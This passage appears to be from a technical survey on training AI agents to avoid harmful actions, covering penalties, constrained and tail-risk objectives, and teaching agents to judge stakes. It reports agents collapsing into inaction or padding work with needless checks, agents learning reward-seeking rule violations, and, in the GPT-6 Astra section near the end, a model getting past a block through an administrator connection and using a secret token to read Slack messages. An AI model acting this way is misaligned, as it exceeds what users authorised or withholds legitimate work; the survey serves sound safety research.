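An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps, so penalising lack of progress encourages it to stop. Penalising specific mistakes can do the same if nothing rewards success. To test this, Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean with a penalty for each failed proof step and no other reward. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because the surest way to avoid errors was not to attempt a proof. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. An outcome reward may not prevent it if the agent never earns that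 reward, because only the penalty then differs between attempts.

The fulfilment credit is meant to steer the agent towards the right action as well as away from the wrong one. On the administration and service tasks, removing it made learning slower and less stable. But when Li and Shi added a credit to the theorem-proving penalty, one run reached 100% success and the other two still collapsed. The most consistent results came from giving credit for progress only if the proof eventually succeeded, with no penalty.

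A credit also cannot reinforce an action the agent never tries. In one test, the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported a successful write but changed nothing. The agent never read the access-control file, even when its instructions included the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. After Li and Shi added one scripted demonstration, the agent succeeded on all held-out tasks. A developer who wants agents to look for a backup before deleting something may also need to give them a demonstration.

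Li and Shi also had the model judge its own conduct, to test whether written rules were necessary. The self-judge caught every violation, and only about 6% of its flags were wrong. But agents trained on its penalties averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. Agents trained with written rules and the same penalties averaged 0.38 violations. Their average task success was only 33%, and the spread suggests that one of the three runs succeeded and the others did not.

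Even reliable rules can cause trouble if they stay in force too long. On a series of file-editing tasks, agents that kept receiving path scores after learning to comply gradually padded their episodes with unnecessary checks. Li and Shi recommend phasing the scores out once compliance is steady.

Rules can also fit a task badly. On an airline customer-service benchmark, a general rule about confirming before acting led the agent to stop taking the risky actions altogether within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as never modifying a basic-economy booking, did not have this effect. But agents trained with these rules reached an average training reward of only 0.35, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the outcome alone. Even when rules specify which changes the airline permits, the agent still has to work out which one the customer wants.

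### Penalties when the agent usually succeeds

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested a penalty on tasks that the agent could nearly always complete. A four-billion-parameter model had to finish a set of computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an external service, and its instructions limited the number of requests. Exceeding the limit got more work done and earned more reward. The penalty was simpler than Li and Shi's. The grader subtracted 1 from the reward for the whole attempt if the record contained any violation. Shen used neither fulfilment credit nor demonstrations.

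| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of possible work done under the restricted allowance | 68% | 91% | 69% |
| Attempts that used extra requests when allowed | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

All three versions of the model reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so the penalty did not cause inaction. The agent did do less work than when trained on task reward alone, because it had to stay within the allowance. When Shen raised the allowance, the agent sent more requests. In one pair of otherwise identical tasks, it sent 9 requests under the lower allowance and 17 under the higher one, without exceeding either. It had learned to follow the stated allowance rather than to avoid sending requests in general.

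The model probably needed no demonstrations because it already complied in nearly three-quarters of attempts before training. It did not have to discover careful behaviour, unlike the agent that never read the access-control file. Timing also mattered, because when Shen introduced the penalty only after a model had learned to exceed its allowance, further training reduced but did not eliminate the violations.

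For a penalty on the whole attempt, Shen derives the minimum size:

λ > V(shortcut) − V(compliant)

V(shortcut) is the highest reward the agent could earn by breaking a rule, and V(compliant) is the highest it could earn without breaking one. Shen could calculate or bound these values because the tasks had known solutions. In ordinary software work, nobody knows the best possible shortcut, and a more capable agent might find one whose extra reward exceeds the penalty.

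The rules also have to cover less common temptations. In another experiment without a penalty, only a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable violation, yet after 128 training updates the agent committed such violations in 97.9% of test attempts with a restricted allowance. Leaving a minority of tasks without a rule could therefore be enough to teach the agent to commit violations habitually.

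### How scaling changes the strength of a penalty

Li and Shi scale the outcome and path rewards separately so that neither outweighs the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that adding the rewards before scaling them can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose two attempts can each earn one point for finishing a task and one for doing it carefully. If one attempt earns nothing and the other earns both points, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second attempt earns only the point for finishing, the advantages are the same, so the extra care earns no additional credit. Scaling each reward separately before adding them gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the first case and leaves the second unchanged.

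Liu and colleagues also warn that a model may concentrate on whichever reward is easier to earn, even if the developer gives the harder one more weight. For an agent, avoiding forbidden steps may well be easier than finishing the task. They suggest giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a set level, much like the theorem-proving credit that depended on a complete proof. The drawback is that when every attempt in a group fails, none earns the easier reward, so that reward no longer helps the agent learn from failures.

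Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a larger penalty from having a larger effect, but it can also give a small penalty a strong effect. In the group of four failed attempts, the path advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73 whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.005. A developer who picks a low penalty to be safe may therefore not reduce how hard training pushes the agent in such groups.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports a severe case of this problem with a different kind of extra reward. Agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Under the usual scaling, they ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing no tasks, because they drifted into situations where nothing surprising happened. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation restored success to 51.6%, close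 to the 49.5% for agents with no prediction bonus. Scaling the two rewards separately prevented the collapse, but success reached only 31% in one run and 42% in another.

Penalties for harm do not necessarily behave like prediction bonuses. The agents in Wang's comparison runs had a small penalty for invalid actions, scaled the same way, and none collapsed. But the experiments also show that a signal is not useful just because it varies. When Wang gave agents random rewards that varied as much as the prediction bonus, success fell to 23.4%. So a path score has to distinguish attempts for a reason that matters to the user.

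One way to limit interference is to use path scores less often. *VeriGate* (2026), a training method tested on mathematics, applies step-by-step scores only to groups in which every attempt has failed. This would suit an agent that is still learning a task but do little about recklessness. In the bug-fixing example, six of the eight attempts succeeded, so the method would not have penalised deleting the directory.

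### Harms that no rule covers

Li and Shi wrote most of their rules by hand. On the file-editing tasks, they found that three general rules could train agents almost as efficiently. These rules relied on error codes and on labels showing whether each tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes something. Such labels can support rules about procedure, like reading a file before overwriting it, but they would not have stopped OpenAI's agent from deleting machines 5, 6 and 7 instead of 1, 2 and 3. A developer could write a rule that compares each deleted machine with the names in the user's request, but only after thinking of that mistake.

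A language model can instead classify each step as safe or unsafe. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) did this for an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. A judge model scored the final answer to each harmful request and every search query, with a penalty for unsafe queries and a smaller reward for safe ones. When the agent was trained only for correct answers, 32–87% of its answers were harmful, depending on the test set. Adding the judge's scores reduced this to 2.2% or less, with about the same accuracy on ordinary questions. Without the scores for individual queries, the harmful share was 4–9%, so the reward for the final answer accounted for most of the improvement.

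The agent also searched much less when it received a harmful request. It searched in 63–73% of these cases after training for correct answers alone, but in only 5–22% after the safety training. After safety training without the query scores, it searched in 28–42%. Searching less may be the right response to a request for help with a crime, but the agent did so even though safe searches were rewarded. The penalty for an unsafe query was 3.5 times the reward for a safe one.

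Harmful side effects may look like ordinary work, which makes them harder to recognise than harmful queries, whose wording usually gives them away. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) points out that training can still improve the agent despite random grading errors, but a test that ignores a side effect makes the same error on every attempt. Model judges often miss these effects too. In one comparison that the paper cites, the judge that detected the most bad side effects correctly identified the problem in only 24.1% of 232 runs.

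## Constraints and tail-risk objectives

A fixed penalty has to outweigh the reward from the best available shortcut, which developers seldom know. Critics of fixed penalties therefore want to change what training maximises. In constrained training, the developer sets a limit on harm and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the agent stays within that limit. Risk-sensitive training gives extra weight to the worst results.

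Limits are also closer to how people state requirements, as Han (2026) points out in *Safety as a Budget*. An operator might want a model that helps with at most a few per cent of harmful requests and refuses at most a few per cent of legitimate ones. Developers don't know in advance which reward weight will produce those rates, so they train a model, measure its behaviour, change the weight and train again.

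### From a fixed price to a budget

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a budget, d. If R is the total reward in an episode and C the total cost, the agent should

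maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E means the average over many episodes. For the disk-space task, C could be 1 if the agent destroys files the user needs and 0 otherwise. A budget of d = 0.005 then allows one such loss in 200 episodes.

The usual way to solve this problem is to combine both parts in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, sets the penalty per unit of cost C. Training updates the agent to raise L and updates λ to lower it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that while λ is fixed, the agent is learning from the reward R − λC. A constraint therefore works like a penalty whose size changes during training.

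Each round of training has three steps. The agent attempts a batch of tasks and learns from R − λC. The algorithm then measures the batch's average cost, Ĉ. Finally, it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

The constant η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 20, and the agent always takes the shortcut, which destroys files in 2% of episodes. The average cost exceeds the budget by 0.015, so λ rises by 0.3 per round. After 17 rounds it reaches 5.1, just above 5, the value at which the two methods tie, and training starts to favour the careful method. If the agent stops taking the shortcut entirely, the average cost falls to zero and λ drops by 0.1 per round until training favours the shortcut again. Ideally, λ settles at 5.

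The developer never had to calculate the penalty of 5. If the agent later found a shortcut that earned more, its extra losses would push the penalty up again, whereas a fixed penalty would not change. However, the method often works less smoothly than in this example. It is guaranteed to find the best policy only with unlimited data, and *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) identifies oscillating multipliers as a common source of instability.

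A risk budget also gives the agent a reason to use it up. In the disk-space problem, the optimal agent takes the shortcut in 25% of episodes, which brings its risk to exactly the 0.5% limit (25% of 2%). It earns 0.825 on average, compared with 0.8 for an agent that is always careful. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in an agent crossing a grid with lava tiles, whose violation rate rose towards the 1% limit.

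For irreversible harm, a developer might prefer a budget of zero. Under the update rule, λ could then rise but never fall. Any false alarm from the detector would raise λ, even for an agent that did no harm.

### Constrained training for language models

In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation, which brought these constraints to neural networks. It chooses each update so that the predicted cost stays within the budget, instead of waiting for a multiplier to adjust. However, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the simpler Lagrangian methods kept to their budgets more consistently in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

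Safe RLHF, by Josef Dai and colleagues (2023), applied the Lagrangian method to chatbots. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, trains one model to predict each, and maximises predicted helpfulness while keeping average predicted harm below a threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later variant that requires high statistical confidence that the average is below the threshold.

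Group-relative training complicates the Lagrangian because it rescales rewards. If the algorithm combines reward and cost and then divides by the standard deviation of the result, changing λ also changes the divisor, which changes the weight on everything else. Girgis and colleagues scale reward and cost separately before applying the multipliers. They tested this on a three-billion-parameter driving model that had to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable surface and keep to the correct direction of travel. It stayed on the drivable surface in 79% of a set of difficult scenarios before reinforcement learning, 89% after training with combined scaling, and 93% with separate scaling. The target was 99%, and the score for progress along the route fell from 0.84 to 0.80.

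In some cases the multiplier has no effect. If the base reward on a harmful request is 1 − p, where p is the estimated harm in the answer, a penalty of λp makes the reward 1 − (1 + λ)p. Han shows that the standard deviation of the rewards also contains the factor 1 + λ, so dividing by it cancels the multiplier. In experiments with a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. The model gave harmful help on 10.2% of adversarial requests, compared with 8.9% after training without a budget.

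A biased detector causes a different problem. When λ settles, the measured cost equals the budget d, so if the detector overstates the true rate by b, the true rate is d − b. Han's detector reported that the model refused 18% of harmless requests when the true rate was 2%, a bias of 16 points. Meeting the 10% budget for refusals would have required a true rate of −6%, so the penalty on refusals kept rising and worked against the limit on harmful help. After Han corrected the detector's average and scaled reward and cost separately, harmful help fell to 4.8%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on a test set of 100.

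For agents, the more dangerous bias comes from a detector that misses harm. If it catches only half of all lost files, training with a limit of one loss in 200 episodes leads to an actual rate of one in 100.

### Budgets for agents

Only a few experiments have applied constrained group-relative training to language-model agents. Dong and colleagues tested it on benign tasks with hidden hazards, where ordinary GRPO had made three small models more harmful. On SafeTask, the models trained with a constraint still caused harm in 97% to 99% of hazardous episodes. On CAPE-Bench, the constraint led to less harm than ordinary GRPO for two models (72% versus 86%, and 68% versus 99%) and slightly more for the third (91% versus 86%). All three remained more harmful than before training.

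Such results depend heavily on the budget. Hazards appear in only 12.4% of SafeTask episodes, so a budget that allows harm in more than 12.4% of all episodes would not restrain even an agent that causes harm whenever a hazard appears.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses constrained GRPO to train agents that manage simulated patients, and the costs include missed escalations to urgent care. It caps the safety multiplier λ at 6 because λ would otherwise grow large enough to destabilise training. Once λ reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty again, and the cap determines how careful the agent becomes.

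The largest comparison concerns a different constraint, on resource use. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven objectives for training agents with four and nine billion parameters to complete tasks within stated limits on tokens, tool calls or steps. Two of the objectives used learned penalty weights, and another gave −1 to any attempt that went over its limit. The fixed −1 generally produced the best compliance. An objective that combined a learned penalty weight with a penalty for the size of the overrun came closest on average to the best method at each limit, measured by success within the limit.

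This is evidence against the claim that learned penalties are always better. The method did not divide by the standard deviation, so the fixed penalty kept its full effect. It also capped the learned penalties, which limited how much they could discourage going over budget. An agent can see how many tool calls it has left, but it usually can't tell how likely a deletion is to destroy something important.

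*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a theoretical objection to learned Lagrange multipliers. The Lagrangian method's guarantees apply to an average over the policies produced during training, but nobody can usefully average a large model's parameters in this way. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the budget. This keeps the budget as the target, but developers must again choose the penalty's size.

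Lamb and colleagues also set a separate constraint for each spending limit. With one pooled constraint, an agent could exceed the tight limits and compensate by staying well under the generous ones. Similarly, if an agent works mostly on throwaway test projects and sometimes on live databases, a single limit on harm across both could allow all the harm to fall on the databases.

### Rare disasters within an average budget

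An average doesn't show how cost is spread over episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The multiplier cannot correct this because it responds only to the average, and it would respond the same way to a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode.

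They then measured the problem in trained agents. Five standard algorithms controlled simulated robots that had to reach targets without touching hazards. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, but constrained policy optimisation averaged 19, within the budget of 25, while its worst tenth averaged 139.

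Stricter constraints did not help in these navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods, some of which responded directly to the worst episodes. As the constraints tightened, the robots stopped earning reward, yet the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. In two tasks where robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods, including ordinary Lagrangians with lower budgets, brought the worst tenth within budget with little loss of reward. This seems to be because the running robots could often be safe and successful in the same episode. A software agent that has to delete a folder is in a similar position if it can make a backup first, but not if it has no backups and no way to inspect the folder.

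### Measuring the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result over the worst fraction α of cases. If q(u) is the reward that a share u of episodes fall at or below, then

CVaR_α = (1/α) · ∫₀^α q(u) du

Suppose policy A earns 1 in 98% of episodes and −10 in the other 2%, while policy B always earns 0.7. A's average is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, so ordinary training prefers it. The worst 5% of A's episodes consist of the 2% that earn −10 and another 3% that earn 1, so the CVaR is

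(0.02 × (−10) + 0.03 × 1) / 0.05 = −3.4

B's is 0.7, so an agent trained to maximise CVaR over the worst 5% would choose B. A developer can instead require that the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes stay within the budget. *SafeDojo* (2026), a training method for robot models, similarly applies its budget to the highest costs.

Exponential utility uses every episode but weights bad ones more heavily. It gives a reward r the utility −e^(−κr), where a higher κ means more aversion to risk. The resulting score is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that would be as good as the gamble:

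CE = −(1/κ) · ln E[e^(−κr)]

| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.78 | 0.70 | A |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | −3.40 | 0.70 | B |
| Certainty equivalent, κ = 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.70 | A |
| Certainty equivalent, κ = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.70 | B |
| Certainty equivalent, κ = 1 | −6.09 | 0.70 | B |

Dong and colleagues compare the reward lost by checking to an insurance premium. Choosing B lowers the average reward by 0.08. At κ = 0.1, the user would give up 0.17 in average reward to avoid the risk in A, which is the difference between A's average and its certainty equivalent. This is more than the 0.08 lost by choosing B, so checking is worthwhile.

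One objection to tail objectives is that the penalty should already reflect how bad the loss is. If losing the files were as bad as −15, A's average would be 0.68 and ordinary training would favour B without a special objective. Under expected utility theory, maximising the average reward is the right policy once the reward measures everything that matters to the user, and extra risk aversion counts the same loss twice. The case for a tail objective is therefore practical, since developers may not trust their estimate of a catastrophic loss and standard GRPO largely cancels any increase in the penalty.

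The degree of risk aversion also has to be chosen, and setting it high can greatly reduce average results. In a simple test on historical financial returns, Dong and colleagues' risk-averse method almost always chose one-month Treasury bills, which returned an average of 3.3% a year. GRPO chose the stock market, which returned 12.2%. Many people saving for retirement would prefer the stock market. The two methods made the same choice when one option was best both on average and in the worst cases, as in a second test on planting dates for maize.

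### A tail objective for tool-using agents

Dong and colleagues call their training method TAP, for Tail-Aware Post-training. It scales the rewards in a group as GRPO does, giving each attempt a score zᵢ, and then calculates exponential weights:

wᵢ = e^(−2zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−2zⱼ)

Aᵢ = 1 − G · wᵢ

G is the number of attempts in the group. Attempts with lower rewards get larger weights, and training discourages them more strongly. The table shows both methods applied to an invented group of 32 attempts. The agent acts directly in 28 of them and checks first in the other four.

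| Attempts | Reward for each | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 act directly without harm | 0.90 | +0.29 | +1.00 |
| 4 check first | 0.65 | −0.59 | +1.00 |
| 1 acts directly and causes harm | −0.70 | −5.33 | −30.98 |
| Total for the 28 direct attempts | | +2.37 | −3.99 |

Under GRPO, the 27 successes outweigh the one disaster, so training encourages direct action and discourages checking. TAP reverses both effects. An attempt that does nothing also earns a low reward, so the agent can't avoid the heavy weighting by refusing to work.

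The next table gives the main results for the three models. Harm is the percentage of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused damage, and completion is the percentage of safe episodes in which it finished the task.

| Benchmark and model | Harm before training | Harm, GRPO | Harm, TAP | Completion, GRPO | Completion, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 66.5 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
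| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 81.6 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 94.8 |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4 | 86.1 | 27.9 | 84.6 | 74.6 |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6 | 98.6 | 25.4 | 98.7 | 96.1 |

TAP reduced harm in all six cases and greatly lowered the completion rate only for OLMo on CAPE-Bench. On the same benchmark, Qwen learned to ask for permission in almost every episode. On a third benchmark, in which customers sometimes withdrew a request when asked to confirm it, Qwen's harm rate was 51% before training, 55% after GRPO and 3% after TAP. Its completion rate after TAP was only 20%, but this was still higher than before training or after GRPO.

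On SafeTask, the trained agents still caused harm in more than half of the hazardous episodes, perhaps partly because the request to two of the three models included an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible. The researchers kept only SafeTask tasks in which acting directly earned more on average and checking earned more in the worst quarter of outcomes. This selection makes the benchmark a good test of whether the objective matters, but it does not show how common such tasks are in real work. The researchers trained each combination only once, except for Qwen with TAP on SafeTask.

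When Dong and colleagues applied the exponential weights to unscaled rewards, Gemma caused harm in 99.6% of hazardous SafeTask episodes, about the same as with GRPO. As an agent learns, its attempts at a task become more alike, so the differences in reward shrink and, without scaling, the weights even out. Scaling prevents the weights from evening out, but it also discards information about the size of the loss, so the method will not necessarily become more cautious when the files at risk are worth a hundred times more.

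### Evidence from text and reasoning

Other work on tail objectives concerns models that only write text. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Chaudhary and colleagues added CVaR to RLHF in 2024. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to have lower harm scores than the original model. Their method compares whole distributions of harm and allows a choice of which part to emphasise.

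When training emphasized the worst cases, as in CVaR, 97% of the answers were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before either kind of training. The answers were less helpful than Safe RLHF's, and average harm was slightly higher, as expected from a method that accepts a worse average to improve the worst cases. Safety was measured with the same cost model that had guided the training. When a separate model was used to compare answers to unfamiliar harmful requests, the CVaR version won 29% of the comparisons, Safe RLHF won 25%, and the rest were ties.

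Results from mathematical reasoning are even less informative about reckless agents. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dong and colleagues show that with only two possible rewards, exponential utility always ranks policies by their success rate, just as the average reward does. Exponential utility can change how much training focuses on hard problems, but not which behaviour it prefers. The same applies to an agent scored pass or fail on completing its task, so risk aversion alone gives it no reason to avoid destroying files if it still completes the task.

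### Harm that training rarely or never produces

An agent trained on a tail objective can learn only from bad episodes that occur during training. If a loss occurs in 2% of episodes, most groups of eight episodes will not include one, and a developer would need to run 149 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, the developer would need about 30,000.

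TAP can make matters worse by penalizing caution when a group contains no disaster. If seven attempts take the shortcut successfully and one checks first, the careful attempt has the lowest reward. TAP gives it an advantage of −6.87, the same as a catastrophe would receive if the other seven attempts earned equal rewards. Group size therefore matters. At a hazard rate of 8%, the groups of 32 that Dong and colleagues used contain at least one hazardous episode 93% of the time, compared with 49% for groups of eight.

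Developers who control the simulation can also make hazards more common in training. On CAPE-Bench, the researchers put a hazard in 40% of training episodes, although they assumed a real rate of 10%. They then weighted each hazardous episode by 0.25 and each safe one by 1.5, so the agent saw more hazards but was still trained for a 10% hazard rate. This method requires knowing in advance which hazards to add.

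When a failure comes from the model's own unusual choices, a developer has to search for it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that bad outputs receive fewer direct corrections as they become rarer. They train a second model to find outputs that are both bad and reasonably likely, then reduce the main model's probability of producing them. In a small experiment with two-token outputs, standard methods quickly made offensive words less likely and then stalled. The new method kept lowering the probability of those words, with almost no change in average reward.

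*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for estimating how rare a failure is, which periodically shifts sampling toward partial outputs that seem likely to end badly. Both methods were built for text. An equivalent for agents would probably need an environment that can save its state partway through an episode and restart from there many times.

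Training directly on CVaR is also difficult because the agent learns only from the worst episodes. With α at 5%, 950 of every 1,000 episodes contribute nothing, including the best examples of how to do the task. This slows learning, a problem that *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls "blindness to success", a term it takes from Greenberg and colleagues. Early in training, the worst episodes may also be ordinary failures unrelated to harm.

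In a group of 20 attempts or fewer, the worst 5% is a single attempt. *RCSP* (2026), a planning method for mobile robots, avoids relying on the worst case because one freak prediction can make a robot brake, hesitate or take a long detour. Exponential weights lose less information because successful attempts still count, but one very bad attempt can dominate the weighting too.

Constraints and tail-risk objectives only account for harm that the simulation produces and the grader records. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person in a simulation that does not track recipients, the grader records no harm, and the episode would count as safe under a budget, CVaR or exponential utility. SafeTask's 1,295 tasks cover ten kinds of hazard, such as a name that points to a live system instead of a test copy. The test tasks use new scenarios but the same ten kinds of hazard. Claude models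 wrote and reviewed the tasks, and realistic disasters were hard to invent. Of the 515 drafts rejected in the two main training batches, 259 described a catastrophe that someone could have undone.

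## Teaching agents to judge what is at stake

Rules, penalties and budgets all depend on a developer foreseeing a danger. Some developers therefore also want agents to recognise high-stakes actions for themselves. An agent can often tell from its surroundings that a loss would matter, even if no rule covers it. Before OpenAI's agent deleted machines 5, 6 and 7, for example, it could have checked who was using them and whether they held uncommitted work.

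### Clues to the stakes

The table lists facts that bear on the stakes of a computing task, and reasons not to rely on the most obvious clue.

| What matters | Where an agent can look | How a clue can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a system is live | Its name, settings and recent activity | A "test" database may hold the only copy of customer records |
| Who owns a file | Account names, project history, the user's request | Several people may share one account |
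| Whether a copy exists | Backups, snapshots, Git | A backup may be incomplete |
| Who else uses a system | Running jobs, open connections | A monthly job leaves no sign of itself on most days |
| What a credential can reach | The permissions of the account it belongs to | A password from one small project may open a whole company's systems |
| Whether the setting is real | Dates, outside websites, other people's activity | A good simulation looks much like the real thing |

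OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case with conflicting clues about the stakes. In a simulated session, a user asked the model to add fake users to a staging workspace, a separate copy of a system for testing. The model was blocked from doing this the normal way, so it used an administrator's connection to write the memberships directly into the database. The word "staging" suggested that little was at stake, but the block showed that someone had restricted who could make the change. OpenAI classed this as an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

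### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old test database, and there is a probability p that the database is actually live. Deleting a test database earns 1, deleting a live one earns −L, and leaving the database alone earns 0. A check costs c and settles the question. The average rewards are

delete at once: (1 − p) − pL

check first: (1 − p) − c

Checking is therefore better whenever pL > c. For example, if L is 10, c is 0.05 and the chance p that the database is live is 2%, the expected reward is 0.93 for checking and 0.78 for deleting at once. If p is only 0.1%, checking wastes time, because its expected reward is 0.949, compared with 0.989 for deleting at once.

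Penalties and tail objectives make the agent act as though L were larger, but they don't help it identify which databases are likely to be live. An agent that can't estimate p has to check everything or nothing, so better judgement of the stakes could reduce both recklessness and overcaution.

### Training on matched pairs

A developer can teach an agent to judge what is at stake with matched pairs, two versions of a task that differ in only one fact, which changes the right action. For example, a user asks an agent to free up space by deleting a folder of old exports. In one version, the company archive holds a copy of every file. In the other, a log shows that the last transfer to the archive failed. The agent should delete the folder in the first version but keep it and report the problem in the second.

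If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, an agent that ignores the archive averages 0.5 across the pair, whether it always deletes the folder, always keeps it or chooses at random. It can do better only by finding the fact that differs between the two cases. Developers can also use such pairs to measure overcaution.

The clues also have to vary between pairs. If every live database in training has "prod" in its name, the agent can get full marks by looking for "prod". Labels only need to be wrong often enough to make checking worthwhile, which, given the figures above, means that more than one in 200 databases labelled "test" should be live. Most labels should still be right, as they usually are in real work. If half of the live databases had "test" names and half of the test databases had "prod" names, the agent would learn to ignore labels.

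Group-relative training complicates the rewards because it scores the two versions of a task separately. Suppose the agent attempts each version of the database task eight times and checks first in four of them. With the harmless database, attempts without a check earn 1 and attempts with one earn 0.95. With the live database, they earn −10 and −0.05 respectively. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, checking gets an advantage of −1 with the harmless database and +1 with the live one, and the two cancel out. Without that division, the advantages are −0.025 and about +4.98, so training favours checking.

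A simpler remedy is not to penalize commands that only read information. All eight attempts at the harmless version then earn the same reward, so only the dangerous version affects whether the agent checks. A developer could also give a fulfilment credit for a relevant check, but would need to phase it out to prevent the unnecessary checks that Li and Shi observed.

### CaRT and the decision to stop asking

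*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on pairs of examples with minimal differences, to teach them when to stop gathering information rather than how to avoid harm. In the main experiment, a model read a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient and decided after each answer whether there was enough information for a diagnosis.

To build a pair, the researchers looked for a question and answer that raised a separate model's rate of correct diagnosis by at least 50%, at which point the right decision was to stop. They then replaced only that last exchange with a less useful one, so that the rate fell below 30% and the right decision was to continue. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote an explanation for each decision, and a three-billion-parameter model learned to imitate both.

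A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. Training on pairs corrected this, and the model's tendency to stop rose sharply when the patient gave the important answer. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, the full method still chose better stopping points than ordinary training did, but by a smaller margin.

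The value of the written explanations is less clear. On 102 held-out conversations, half of them altered, the untrained model made the right decision 57% of the time. Training on pairs without explanations raised this to 85%, while the full method, which includes explanations, raised it only to 66%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the version without explanations had overfitted. A simple classifier using the models' internal representations did better on the model trained with explanations, 77% to 65%, but this test covered only about 30 conversations.

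CaRT's method could be adapted to teach agents to judge stakes by running an agent in both versions of a scene and measuring how often each possible action causes a loss. CaRT doesn't show that this would work. Its model could always ask another question, and the worst result was a wrong diagnosis in a simulation. An agent about to delete a folder also has a task to finish, which gives it a reason to overlook signs that the deletion would do harm.

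### OpenAI's worked examples

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a large and varied set of examples showing how the principles of its Model Spec apply in real situations. OpenAI says it also taught the model to think through specific challenges, including what common sense means when a model acts through tools. The aim was for the model to apply its judgement to new situations.

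OpenAI then tested the model in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. Without extra instructions about when to seek approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. OpenAI had also changed the mix of pre-training data and the grading during reinforcement learning, so the worked examples may account for only part of the improvement.

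In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times. The staging workspace incident was one of Astra's 34. In another, a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Reading the messages may have helped explain the duplicates, but the token gave Astra access that the user had not clearly authorised.

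### When Claude models acted on real systems

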